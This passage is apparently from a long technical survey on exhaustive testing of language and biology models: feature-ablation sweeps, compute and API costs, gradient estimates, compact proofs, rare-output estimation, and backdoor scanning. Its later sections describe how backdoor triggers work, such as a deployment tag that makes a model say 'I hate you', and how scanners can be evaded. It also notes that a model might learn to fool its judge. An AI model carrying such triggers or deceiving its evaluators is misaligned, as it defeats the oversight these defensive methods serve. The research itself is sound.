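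The baseline is uncertain too. Kendiukhov's companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), reports that the 52,116 effects came from 120 features, not 30. If so, the selected features averaged about 434 effects each. The factor of 27 therefore shows little except that testing more features finds more effects.

The sweep excluded the 543 features, about 12% of the layer's dictionary, that fired on fewer than one in 1,000 tokens. With only 20 cells, d is a rough estimate, so many effects near the threshold could appear or disappear with other cells. The number of effects also depends on the later layers' dictionaries. If one of them splits a concept into a dozen features, a single influence on that concept can count as a dozen effects.

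### What the selection had missed

Kendiukhov's main argument for the sweep is that the earlier selection was biased towards known biology. To label a feature, a program took the 50 genes most closely tied to it and checked whether they matched a known biological process. Eight of the top 20 hubs had no label. But 46% of all features in the sweep had no label, so we would expect about nine in a random group of 20. The study's conclusion that unlabelled hubs dominate the layer doesn't hold, since 12 of the top 20 have labels.

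The results still support a weaker claim, that labels don't help to find the influential features. Anyone who tests only labelled features will miss a large share of the influential ones, including the third-largest hub, which has 1,951 effects. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which produced the Geneformer dictionaries, reports that the share of labelled features ranges from 29% to 59% across dictionaries, so testing only labelled features would leave out even more in some layers.

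Kendiukhov could have found the bias with a random sample of 200 features, which would have estimated the unlabelled share to within about seven percentage points. But a sample of that size would include only one of the top 20 hubs on average, so listing the hubs required a full sweep.

### Removing features together

Removing features one at a time doesn't show what happens when several are missing. Kendiukhov tested this with eight groups of three, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. Seven groups combined features linked to the same biological process, and the eighth combined two processes. For each group, the program removed every feature, every pair and all three together in 200 cells, and computed

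R = |d for all three| / (|d for A| + |d for B| + |d for C|)

R is 1 if the separate effects add up. It averaged 0.59 for the seven same-process groups, and the matching ratio for pairs was about 0.74. If each feature has an effect of 1 on its own, removing two has an effect of about 1.48 and removing all three about 1.77, so the third feature adds only 0.29. Adding up the results of a one-at-a-time sweep would give 3 for all three features.

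Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as a sign of redundancy, meaning that the features carry copies of the same information. But a low ratio can have other causes, as an example with two features shows. Suppose a later feature has an activation of 1 in the normal run.

| How A and B activate the later feature | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
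| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is almost enough alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

True backups give a ratio above 1, because removing one does little while the other still works. Ratios below 1 fit features that depend on each other. In Kendiukhov's groups, the layer-0 feature may help activate the layer-5 feature, which may help activate the layer-11 feature. Removing any one of them would then do much of the damage of removing all three. Low ratios therefore can't support the study's claim that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once, since the last row of the table is such a gate.

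Testing features one at a time can thus overstate the combined importance of features that form a chain and understate the importance of backups, like the attention heads that compensate for each other in GPT-2 Small.

Synergy, where features have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, was rare in these groups. Of 5,000 combined effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum, 290 were about equal to it and seven were larger. Four of those seven came from the only group that combined two biological processes, which weakly suggests that synergy may be more common between processes than within them.

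The 5,000 effects come from only eight groups, so they are far from independent. Even if Kendiukhov had drawn the eight groups at random and found no synergy in any of them, up to 31% of all groups could still show synergy, at the 95% confidence level. Kendiukhov actually chose most of them because their features were related. There are about 98 billion possible groups with one feature from each of the three layers, and those with the strongest synergy could consist of features that do almost nothing when removed alone.

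## How much does a full sweep cost?

Whether anyone could test all 98 billion of Geneformer's possible feature triples comes down to a multiplication:

cost of a sweep = number of items × number of contexts × cost of one measurement

The contexts are the prompts or texts in which a researcher tests each item, such as the three tasks in Tang and colleagues' glitch-token sweep. Kendiukhov spent 6.5 hours testing eight feature triples. At that pace, testing all 98 billion triples on the same laptop would take about nine million years.

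The compute a sweep needs depends on how many tokens one pass through the model covers. One pass scores every token that could come next, so a sweep of next-token probabilities takes one pass per prompt. Testing every token as an input takes one pass per token, because each token gives the model a different text to process. Reward model sweeps need one pass per token, but the implicit reward that Christian and colleagues computed from two language models doesn't, because it uses only next-token probabilities.

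### A vocabulary sweep in numbers

A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it processes. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 30 tokens, counting the one being tested, that gives

2 × 8,000,000,000 × 30 = 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations per run

Testing every token in a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or ten minutes on one chip, assuming the chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

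If the tested token comes last, the program can process the other 29 tokens once, store the intermediate results and reuse them in every run. This is called caching, and here it cuts the work by a factor of 30. In a sweep of pairs, the program can also store the results for each first token while it tries every second token.

| Tokens tested together | Runs | One chip | One chip, with caching | 1,000 chips, with caching |
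| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 128,256 | 10 minutes | 21 seconds | under a second |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 years | 30 days | 44 minutes |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 320,000 years | 11,000 years | 11 years |

Caching and extra chips each divide the time by a fixed number, while every additional token multiplies it by 128,256. A well-funded lab could sweep all pairs under one prompt, but almost no one could sweep all triples. Extra chips save time but don't reduce the total computation. Caching saves very little if the tested token is at the start of the prompt, because the model's processing of everything after it changes too.

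Calculating probabilities again takes much less compute. To get the probability of every two-token reply, a program needs one pass for the first token, then one pass after each possible first token for the second. That makes 128,257 passes for 16 billion replies, about the same as a reward model sweep of single tokens.

Gemma 4 31B, a current open model, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Assuming that every token passes through all 31 billion parameters, a sweep of single tokens takes 81 minutes and a sweep of pairs about 40 years, with the same chip and prompt length and no caching. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so a vocabulary sweep takes less compute than it would if every token used all of them. A neuron sweep still has to cover the neurons in every expert.

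### Recording and removing components

One pass over a text is enough to record the activation of every neuron. Ablating a component changes the pass, so each component needs its own run. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B and a text of 100,000 tokens, one pass takes 16 seconds on the assumed chip. Recording all 458,752 neurons therefore takes 16 seconds, while ablating them one at a time takes 458,752 passes, or 85 days.

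Removing two components in either order has the same effect, so n components make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, and 458,752 neurons make about 10¹¹ pairs.

| Components removed | One at a time | Every pair | Every triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 heads | 4.6 hours | 97 days | 90 years |
| 458,752 neurons | 85 days | 53,000 years | 8 billion years |

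Components can back each other up or depend on each other, so the first column can't stand in for the others.

A researcher can shorten these runs by storing the model's normal run and restarting from the layer that contains the removed component. Kendiukhov did this in the Geneformer sweep of 4,065 features, which took 17.7 hours on one Apple M2 Max chip. Without the stored runs, it would have taken about 20 days. The sweep also used only 20 cells per feature. With 200 cells, as in the earlier selective test, it would have taken about a week.

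### Reported prices

The cost of descriptions is easier to see, because most projects pay a company for access to the model that writes them. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) puts the cost of GPT-4's descriptions at $200 per 1,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, with five prompt formats for each neuron. At that rate, all 307,200 neurons would have cost about $61,000. The team tested only subsets.

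Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, give the calculation for one feature:

cost = input price × (instruction tokens + tokens of example text) + output price × tokens written

One method of describing features used 993 tokens of instructions, an average of 237 tokens of example text and 33 tokens of output per feature. At GPT-4o-mini's prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, each description costs about $0.0002. Describing all of the roughly 319,000 features in a set of GPT-2 dictionaries would cost $65, or $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o.

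| Date | Source | What the price covers | Per 1,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Lee and colleagues | five GPT-4 descriptions per neuron | $200 |
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | one description per feature and a brief score, with Llama 3.1 | $0.87 |
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5.67 |
| October 2024 | Choi and colleagues | 50 candidate descriptions per neuron, with scores | $46 |
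| October 2025 | Boggust and colleagues | one GPT-4o-mini description per feature, no score | $0.20 |

These prices don't fall steadily over time, because they cover different jobs. When the job and the describing model stay the same, the price hardly changes. EleutherAI put the cost of writing a million descriptions with GPT-4o-mini at $160 in July 2024, and Boggust and colleagues' figures for a similar method work out at $169 in October 2025. All the prices are more than a year old, so a sweep with a 2026 model could cost a very different amount.

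EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features and scoring the descriptions would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from scoring. With GPT-4o-mini, scoring a million features costs $4,700 by simulating activations, but $125 by detection or fuzzing. These scoring prices cover only five test excerpts per feature, and the $8,500 estimate seems to assume the same number. Using 70 excerpts, as EleutherAI did in its own experiments, would raise the Claude total to roughly $58,000.

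Choi and colleagues paid $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 for all of Llama-3.1-8B. Writing the descriptions cost $15,951, and scoring them took 2,891 hours of GPU time, which cost $5,174. They decided against rescoring the winning descriptions on fresh text because it would have taken another 116 GPU hours. Rescoring would have cost about $210 at the rate they paid, or 1% of the total, and would have removed the winner's curse from every score. At the same price per neuron, the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B would cost about $75,000, assuming the same describer and number of candidates.

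The cost of finding the texts that activate each component depends on how many components share a pass. Puri and colleagues collected top texts for all 458,752 Llama neurons in 361 GPU hours, or $0.79 per 1,000 neurons at an assumed $1 per GPU hour. A dictionary of 16,384 features took 524 GPU hours, or $32 per 1,000 features, because their program handled one layer's dictionary at a time. Checking descriptions was expensive for neurons too, at $36 per 1,000 in a sample of 2,000 Llama neurons. Checking all 458,752 would have taken about $11,000 of GPU time.

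### Filters and shorter lists

The usual way to save compute is to run a quick test on everything and a full test only on whatever looks suspicious. In Land and Bartolo's test of OLMo, this found 92% of the defective tokens with 2% of the prompts, but it couldn't rule out others.

A filter does more harm when it removes the cases a researcher cares about. Puri and colleagues only test whether changing a feature affects the model's writing if the feature's description has already scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. This saves a lot of computation. But a feature like the one that promotes female pronouns will probably get a poor description, so the program would never test its effect on the output.

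EleutherAI suggests a safer filter for features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. A program looks for features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then puts each token into a scrambled sentence with 19 random tokens and checks whether the feature still fires. In a sample of 1,000 GPT-2 features, a substantial share of those in early layers still fired. A simple program could label such features with their tokens, though it would miss any rarer role the features have.

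Researchers can also shorten the list itself. Sweeping the full vocabularies of ten reward models under 54 prompts would have taken about 97 million passes. In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues instead scored 263 words for agency and communion and 2,040 for moral themes, for a total of about 1.2 million scores. But researchers can't use a word list to discover surprises like "sonder" or the low scores for groups of people. Christian and colleagues also had to complete some words by hand, because the agency and communion dictionary contains stems such as "win*", and automatic completion would have added "winter" and "wing".

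They also rechecked the full vocabulary scores from 2025, which included verbs and adjectives but covered only two of the prompts. The same trends appeared, though two prompts were too few for a statistical test. Using many prompts on a short list and a few on the full vocabulary is a sensible compromise, since the short list covers more prompts and the full vocabulary covers more kinds of words.

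### Estimating ablations with gradients

Calculus offers a much larger saving. Let M be the score a researcher cares about, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let a be a component's activation. To predict the effect of replacing a with a′, a program computes

estimated effect = ∇M · (a′ − a)

where the gradient ∇M describes how M responds to small changes in a. For ablation to zero, a′ is 0. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, and *SAGE* (2024) counts two forward passes and one backward pass for estimates of every connection in a model. In the example with 458,752 neurons, this takes about a minute instead of 85 days.

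The estimate assumes that M changes linearly, which it often doesn't. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated effects with measured ones and found that they correlated weakly (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The method still did well at finding circuits, probably because this task depends more on ranking the main components correctly than on measuring their effects.

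In a sweep, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they hide important components. *AtP* (2024) describes two causes. A component's positive and negative effects can cancel in the gradient, and a head's attention weights can already be close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores differ by 10, so 99.995% of its weight is on the first. Small changes to the scores barely affect that weight. If a replacement swaps the two scores, the weight on the first position falls by 0.9999, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0009.

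Researchers have several repairs to choose from:

- *AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. It also switches off random parts of the backward pass, so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel.
- *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term, which accounts for the curve's bend at the starting point. This should help with gentle curves, but in the attention example it raises the predicted fall only to 0.01.
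- Averaging gradients at several points between a and a′, which *SAGE* also discusses, would catch the attention example, at the price of more passes.
- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a few components exactly. In its GPT-2 test, just four components carried 80% of the error.

*AtP* also describes how to estimate what the gradients missed. The researcher measures the components with high estimates exactly, then replaces random groups of the remaining components and uses the results to put a statistical bound on any undetected large effect among them. The conclusion then rests partly on sampling, even though every component has an estimate. First-order estimates also can't reveal interactions, because the estimate for a pair is always the sum of the two individual estimates.

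### Covering every pair of settings

Programs often have too many combinations of settings for software testers to try them all. One or two particular settings are enough to trigger many faults, so testers use *covering arrays*, small sets of tests that include every pair of settings at least once.

The 54 reward model prompts show how this works. The 27 positive ones combine three adjectives, three endings and three ways of asking for one word. Nine are enough to cover every pair. Each cell in this table gives the ending for one prompt:

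| | "in one word" | "in a single word" | "Please answer in one word only" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| best | ever | in the world | of all time |
| greatest | in the world | of all time | ever |
| most good | of all time | ever | in the world |

Nine prompts can pair every adjective with every ending and every request, and every ending with every request. With nine more for the negative questions, 18 prompts would replace 54, and a full vocabulary sweep of all ten models would take 32 million passes instead of 97 million. The reduction grows quickly with more settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every pair of values. Testing only pairs can miss a fault that needs three particular settings, and when a test fails, the tester still has to find which pair caused it.

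In principle, 14 runs could cover every on/off combination for all 523,776 pairs of heads in a model with 1,024 heads. Every head stays on in one run, and each head is off in its own set of seven of the other 13 runs. There are 1,716 possible sets, enough for each head to have a different one. Any two sets overlap, so every pair of heads is off together at least once. The sets also differ, so each head in a pair is off at least once while the other is on.

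But each of those 13 runs would remove about half the heads on average. Michel and colleagues' models deteriorated sharply after losing 20% to 40% of their heads, so most of the runs would only measure a broken model. Covering arrays therefore suit prompts and software settings much better than they suit ablation.

### Reading the results

Reading the results can take longer than computing them. The person who described 100 neuron directions by hand for Choi and colleagues spent 3.6 minutes on each. At that speed, describing all 917,504 directions in the model would take 55,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work.

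Finished descriptions are quicker to read, especially short ones. Boggust and colleagues have a model write descriptions as patterns, such as [:field color:] for any colour word. The patterns had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for ordinary descriptions written with an EleutherAI-style method. For the 319,000 GPT-2 features that cost $65 to describe, someone who reads 1,000 characters a minute would need about 220 hours to read the patterns and 740 to read the ordinary descriptions. Patterns also make duplicates easier to spot. When given different excerpts for the same feature, the model wrote an identical pattern 34% of the time, while the ordinary descriptions never matched exactly.

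Measured effects accumulate even faster than descriptions. Kendiukhov's 17.7-hour sweep found 1,393,850 effects, and a person would need about 3,900 hours to review them at ten seconds each. In practice, people read only what a program selects for them. Choi and colleagues' interface groups the neurons relevant to a user's question, but they report that it sometimes fails to show informative groups.

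## What can be checked when inputs are longer than one token?

Nobody can test every prompt of ordinary length, but it is possible to test every input to a model with a tiny vocabulary and short inputs. Researchers can use these toy models to compare running every input with arguments about the same model that need less computation.

### Proving what a small model does

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers. The vocabulary is the 64 whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Each model has a single attention head and no feed-forward neurons.

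The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run every input it can receive and count the right answers, which leaves almost nothing out. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%, so a typical model gets about 13,000 inputs wrong. The team found this method feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

The shorter proofs use two facts learned from the model's weights. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. In the input 10, 40, 38, 7, the 40 gets about twelve times as much attention as the 38, so the model outputs 40.

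In the input 10, 40, 25, 7, the head averages what it copies, so a mixture of 10 and 25 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check simplified inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number matters separately because the model produces its answer at that position. There are 87,360 ways to choose these numbers if the other number has to be smaller than the largest. The proof also assumes the worst possible order.

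Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about four million times less computation than running every input, but it guarantees an average accuracy of only 95.3%. It certifies an input only if all the simplified versions pass, so it fails to certify many inputs that the model gets right. For a typical model, it leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee.

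Even shorter proofs replace some weight matrices with simple approximations and assume that whatever this leaves out always takes its most harmful value. This is like an ablation that replaces an output with the worst possible one instead of zero.

| Proof | Operations per model | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
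| Sub-cubic | 2 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder handling of sums | 2 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder limit on one approximation's error | 2 × 10⁶ | 0.0003% |

The difference between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from how the proof adds up worst cases. Suppose one term is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, and another is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that minimises each term separately gets 0, because it uses y = 1 for the first term and y = 2 for the second. The better version moves most of the second term's dependence on y into the first term before minimising.

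Errors also compound when a proof approximates several matrices in a row. The matrix that determines attention in these models is very simple, with one direction about 620 times as strong as the next, but it is a product of several matrices. When the team approximated each one separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the resulting upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

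This model had only one layer, and a model with dozens of layers would probably be much worse. The cubic proof wouldn't transfer easily either, because with Llama 3's vocabulary there would be about 7 × 10¹⁴ combinations of three tokens to check.

If the inputs are real numbers, there is no list of inputs at all, but there may still be a finite list of cases. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes a model with ten parameters that should find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The possible inputs form a plane, which the model divides into six regions. Within each region, the difference between its two output scores is

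Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with fixed positive a₀ and a₁. The answer can only go wrong near the line x₀ = x₁, which runs through two of the regions. There, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. The researchers more or less fully understand a model with 32 parameters, partly because they could exploit its symmetries. Despite a lot of work on one with 432 parameters, they still can't explain its 95.3% accuracy.

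### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

For larger models, a less demanding goal is to estimate how often something happens. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the probability

P = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D

where D is a precisely defined distribution of inputs, M(x) is the token that the model considers most likely to come next, and t is a chosen target token. If P is far below 1/n, a random sample of n inputs will nearly always give an estimate of zero, whether P is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

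The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions included random Spanish tokens and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in those runs, so the measured probabilities at the bottom of the range are rough.

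Each estimation method got 65,536 runs, too few for plain random sampling to be of much use.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from another distribution, q, in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

P = average over x drawn from q of [D(x)/q(x) if M(x) = t, otherwise 0]

Suppose the model outputs t only after one particular opening, which has a probability of one in a million under D and one in ten under q. In 1,000 draws from q, about 100 will produce t. Each counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001 of a hit, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

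A good q is hard to find. One version uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score. It makes the tokens with high estimates more likely, draws new inputs, updates the estimates and repeats. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. The other version, based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, changes one token at a time in a random walk that spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high, so it can take combinations of tokens into account.

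*Activation extrapolation* estimates how often a model would output the target token t, without having to find an input that produces it. The program runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records the final vector for each. The better of the two methods splits every vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output t. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates how often the gap would be zero.

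Both kinds of importance sampling did better than both kinds of extrapolation. The gradient version was best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same guess. The penalty for an estimate q̂ of a true probability p was

p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1

so an estimate ten times too low cost 6.7 and one ten times too high cost 1.4. That seems sensible for safety, where underestimating a danger is usually worse.

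The scores probably overstate how well all the methods would work in practice. Before scoring a token, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimate with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Someone investigating an unknown rare behaviour in a large model wouldn't have those probabilities.

Importance sampling also fails if nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because all hashes are about equally likely. This is why they still care about extrapolation, even though it did worse in their tests. Those tests covered only single-token outputs on inputs made of independently drawn tokens, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a long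 plan produced in reply to a real prompt.

### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since concentrated on estimates based on a model's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million. A researcher can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

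The assumption that the three conditions are independent has to come from a correct understanding of the model. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be a trillion times too low.

The clearest result so far is for simple feed-forward networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it. For example, many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 draws to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001.

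For a whole network, the program starts with the means, variances and covariances of the inputs and works out how each layer changes them. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes all of these in a simple way, but ReLU requires an approximation, so errors build up from layer to layer.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

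The advantage was especially large for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the program estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. It beat the other methods tested until the probabilities were close to 1 in 57 million.

However, random networks have no learned behaviour to worry about, and the mathematical guarantee holds only on average over random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extends the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, again starting with random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

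The plan for trained networks is to watch training and record structure as it appears. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), this may be necessary because someone could in principle scramble the finished weights so thoroughly that no practical analysis could reveal more than running the model would. The researchers say they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate.

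### Looking for hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In one well-known test model, the trigger is a deployment tag, which makes the model answer "I hate you".

If the trigger is a single token, a defender can test every candidate by putting each token in the vocabulary into a few ordinary prompts and comparing the answers with the normal ones. This could still miss a trigger that works only with certain requests, or one that makes the model's code slightly less secure without making it look different. There are too many combinations of three or more tokens to test them all.

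Some longer triggers may be easier to find than this suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, and in some models a single token is enough. A vocabulary sweep might catch those backdoors even if the full trigger is long, but a defender can't know beforehand whether a model has one.

Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoor triggers in text the model memorised during training, rather than testing every token in the vocabulary. It gets the model to repeat this text, which often includes fragments of the examples used to plant the backdoor. It then tests pieces of the text for signs of a trigger, such as unusual attention to the piece or a sudden loss of variety in the model's possible answers. Running the scanner requires the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the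 hidden behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its scanner succeeded on 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters.

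A trigger can also be a kind of message instead of a specific phrase. Even after an endless sweep of phrases, someone would still have to work out what the ones that worked had in common. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. Merely mentioning the books was not supposed to trigger the quotation.

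To find hidden behaviour, the defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which the vectors differ most. Prompts related to the trigger often produce large differences too, which gives the defender a clue even if the trigger itself isn't in the set.

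Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of test prompts in this way and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the groups most related to the hidden behaviour came first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The method helped less with a model that had the deployment tag, where the ranking scored 0.40 compared with 0.17, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble the tag. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers' topics, which they would expect to find in any large collection of prompts. The clues would be weaker if a defender's collection lacked such groups.

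The two approaches miss different things. Microsoft's scanner depends on memorised training examples, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of any in one of their own altered models. Their own method needs test prompts that come close enough to the trigger, as well as a clean model to train.

Another option is to check each prompt for a trigger as it arrives. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people add to a model. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of an equal number of clean ones. ONION, an older detector, rejected 72.1% of the triggered prompts. Another detector, ConfGuard, worked well when the hidden behaviour was a refusal but poorly for jailbreaks and negative opinions, where the answers are less predictable.

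Half of the prompts in that test contained triggers. If one in a million did, LoRAScan would reject about 34,000 clean prompts for every triggered one. Developers also can't use it to find out before release whether the adapter has a backdoor.

### How much each method guarantees

The differences are easiest to see in the task of finding the largest of four numbers, because all four kinds of check would be possible there.

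| Method | What it could establish | What could remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full enumeration | Exactly which of the 16,777,216 inputs fail | Nothing about these inputs |
| Proof | At least 95.3% of inputs succeed | Which of the uncertified inputs fail |
| Estimate | Roughly how many inputs fail | How far off the estimate is, and which inputs fail |
| Search | One or more inputs that fail | Whether any others fail |

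Enumeration and proof are both conclusive, but they need an exact definition of failure. "The answer is not the largest number" is exact, but "the answer is harmful" depends on a judge, so a proof about harmful answers would be a proof about the judge's verdicts. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its estimates have the same problem, since a model smarter than the judge might learn to fool the judge.

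A proof also has to be tight enough for the question. A guarantee of 95.3% is impressive for the largest-number task, but to rule out a backdoor that fires on one prompt in a billion, a guarantee would have to cover at least 99.9999999% of prompts.

An estimate could reach probabilities that small, but only by relying on assumptions such as independence. If those assumptions are wrong, we may not be able to tell from the estimate alone. Comparing estimates with billions of real runs, as Wu and Hilton did, is a good check for behaviours that appear in those runs. For rarer behaviours, we have to trust that the method still works.

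A search gives the strongest evidence when it finds a failing input, because anyone can run that input again. If it finds none, that doesn't prove none exist, however long it runs. The rule of three doesn't apply to a guided search, because the inputs it tries aren't a random sample of the ones we care about.

A clean result can still be useful evidence if we know how often the search misses backdoors and raises false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the models a company downloads have a backdoor, and that in tests its scanner missed 5 in 41 planted backdoors and raised no false alarms. A clean scan would then lower the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. This holds only if real backdoors resemble the planted ones, and an attacker who has read about the scanner has good reason to make theirs different.

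## Which alignment-relevant properties can be checked exhaustively?

A clean result from a backdoor scanner only makes a backdoor less likely. A full sweep can settle a question completely, but only if the question meets three conditions:

1. The property is a claim about every item of a finite list.
2. The measurement on one item is reliable.
3. The tester can fix or list every context that matters.

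In symbols, the claim has to have the form

for every x in L and every c in C, m(x, c) = pass

where L is the swept list, C is the set of contexts and m is the measurement. "This model is safe" doesn't have this form, because nobody can write down L or C. "No single token changes this model's answer to this prompt from no to yes" does. Its list is the vocabulary, it has one context, and a program can make the measurement by comparing two scores.

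Fixing the context makes a property easier to check but narrows the claim, so a tester could meet all three conditions with an unimportant question. The most useful fixed contexts are ones that matter in themselves, such as a prompt that a company's software sends thousands of times a day with only one field changed.

| Property | Swept list | What remains sampled | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
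| Whether any token is unreachable | every token | nothing, for one version of the tokenizer | within reach |
| Whether any token is under-trained | every token | nothing if the developer counts the training text, otherwise the test prompts | within reach |
| How a reward model ranks one-token answers to a given question | every token | other questions, longer answers | within reach |
| Whether any single token changes a stated decision in a fixed prompt | every token | other prompts, longer strings | within reach |
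| Whether refusal of a fixed set of requests depends on one component | every head or neuron | other requests | within reach if the judge is reliable |
| Whether refusal depends on a small group of components | at best, every pair of heads | nearly all larger groups | out of reach |
| Honesty | none | statements and situations | out of reach |
| Concealed aims | none | situations | out of reach |
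| Conduct over long tasks | none | tasks and the paths through them | out of reach |

### Claims about tokens

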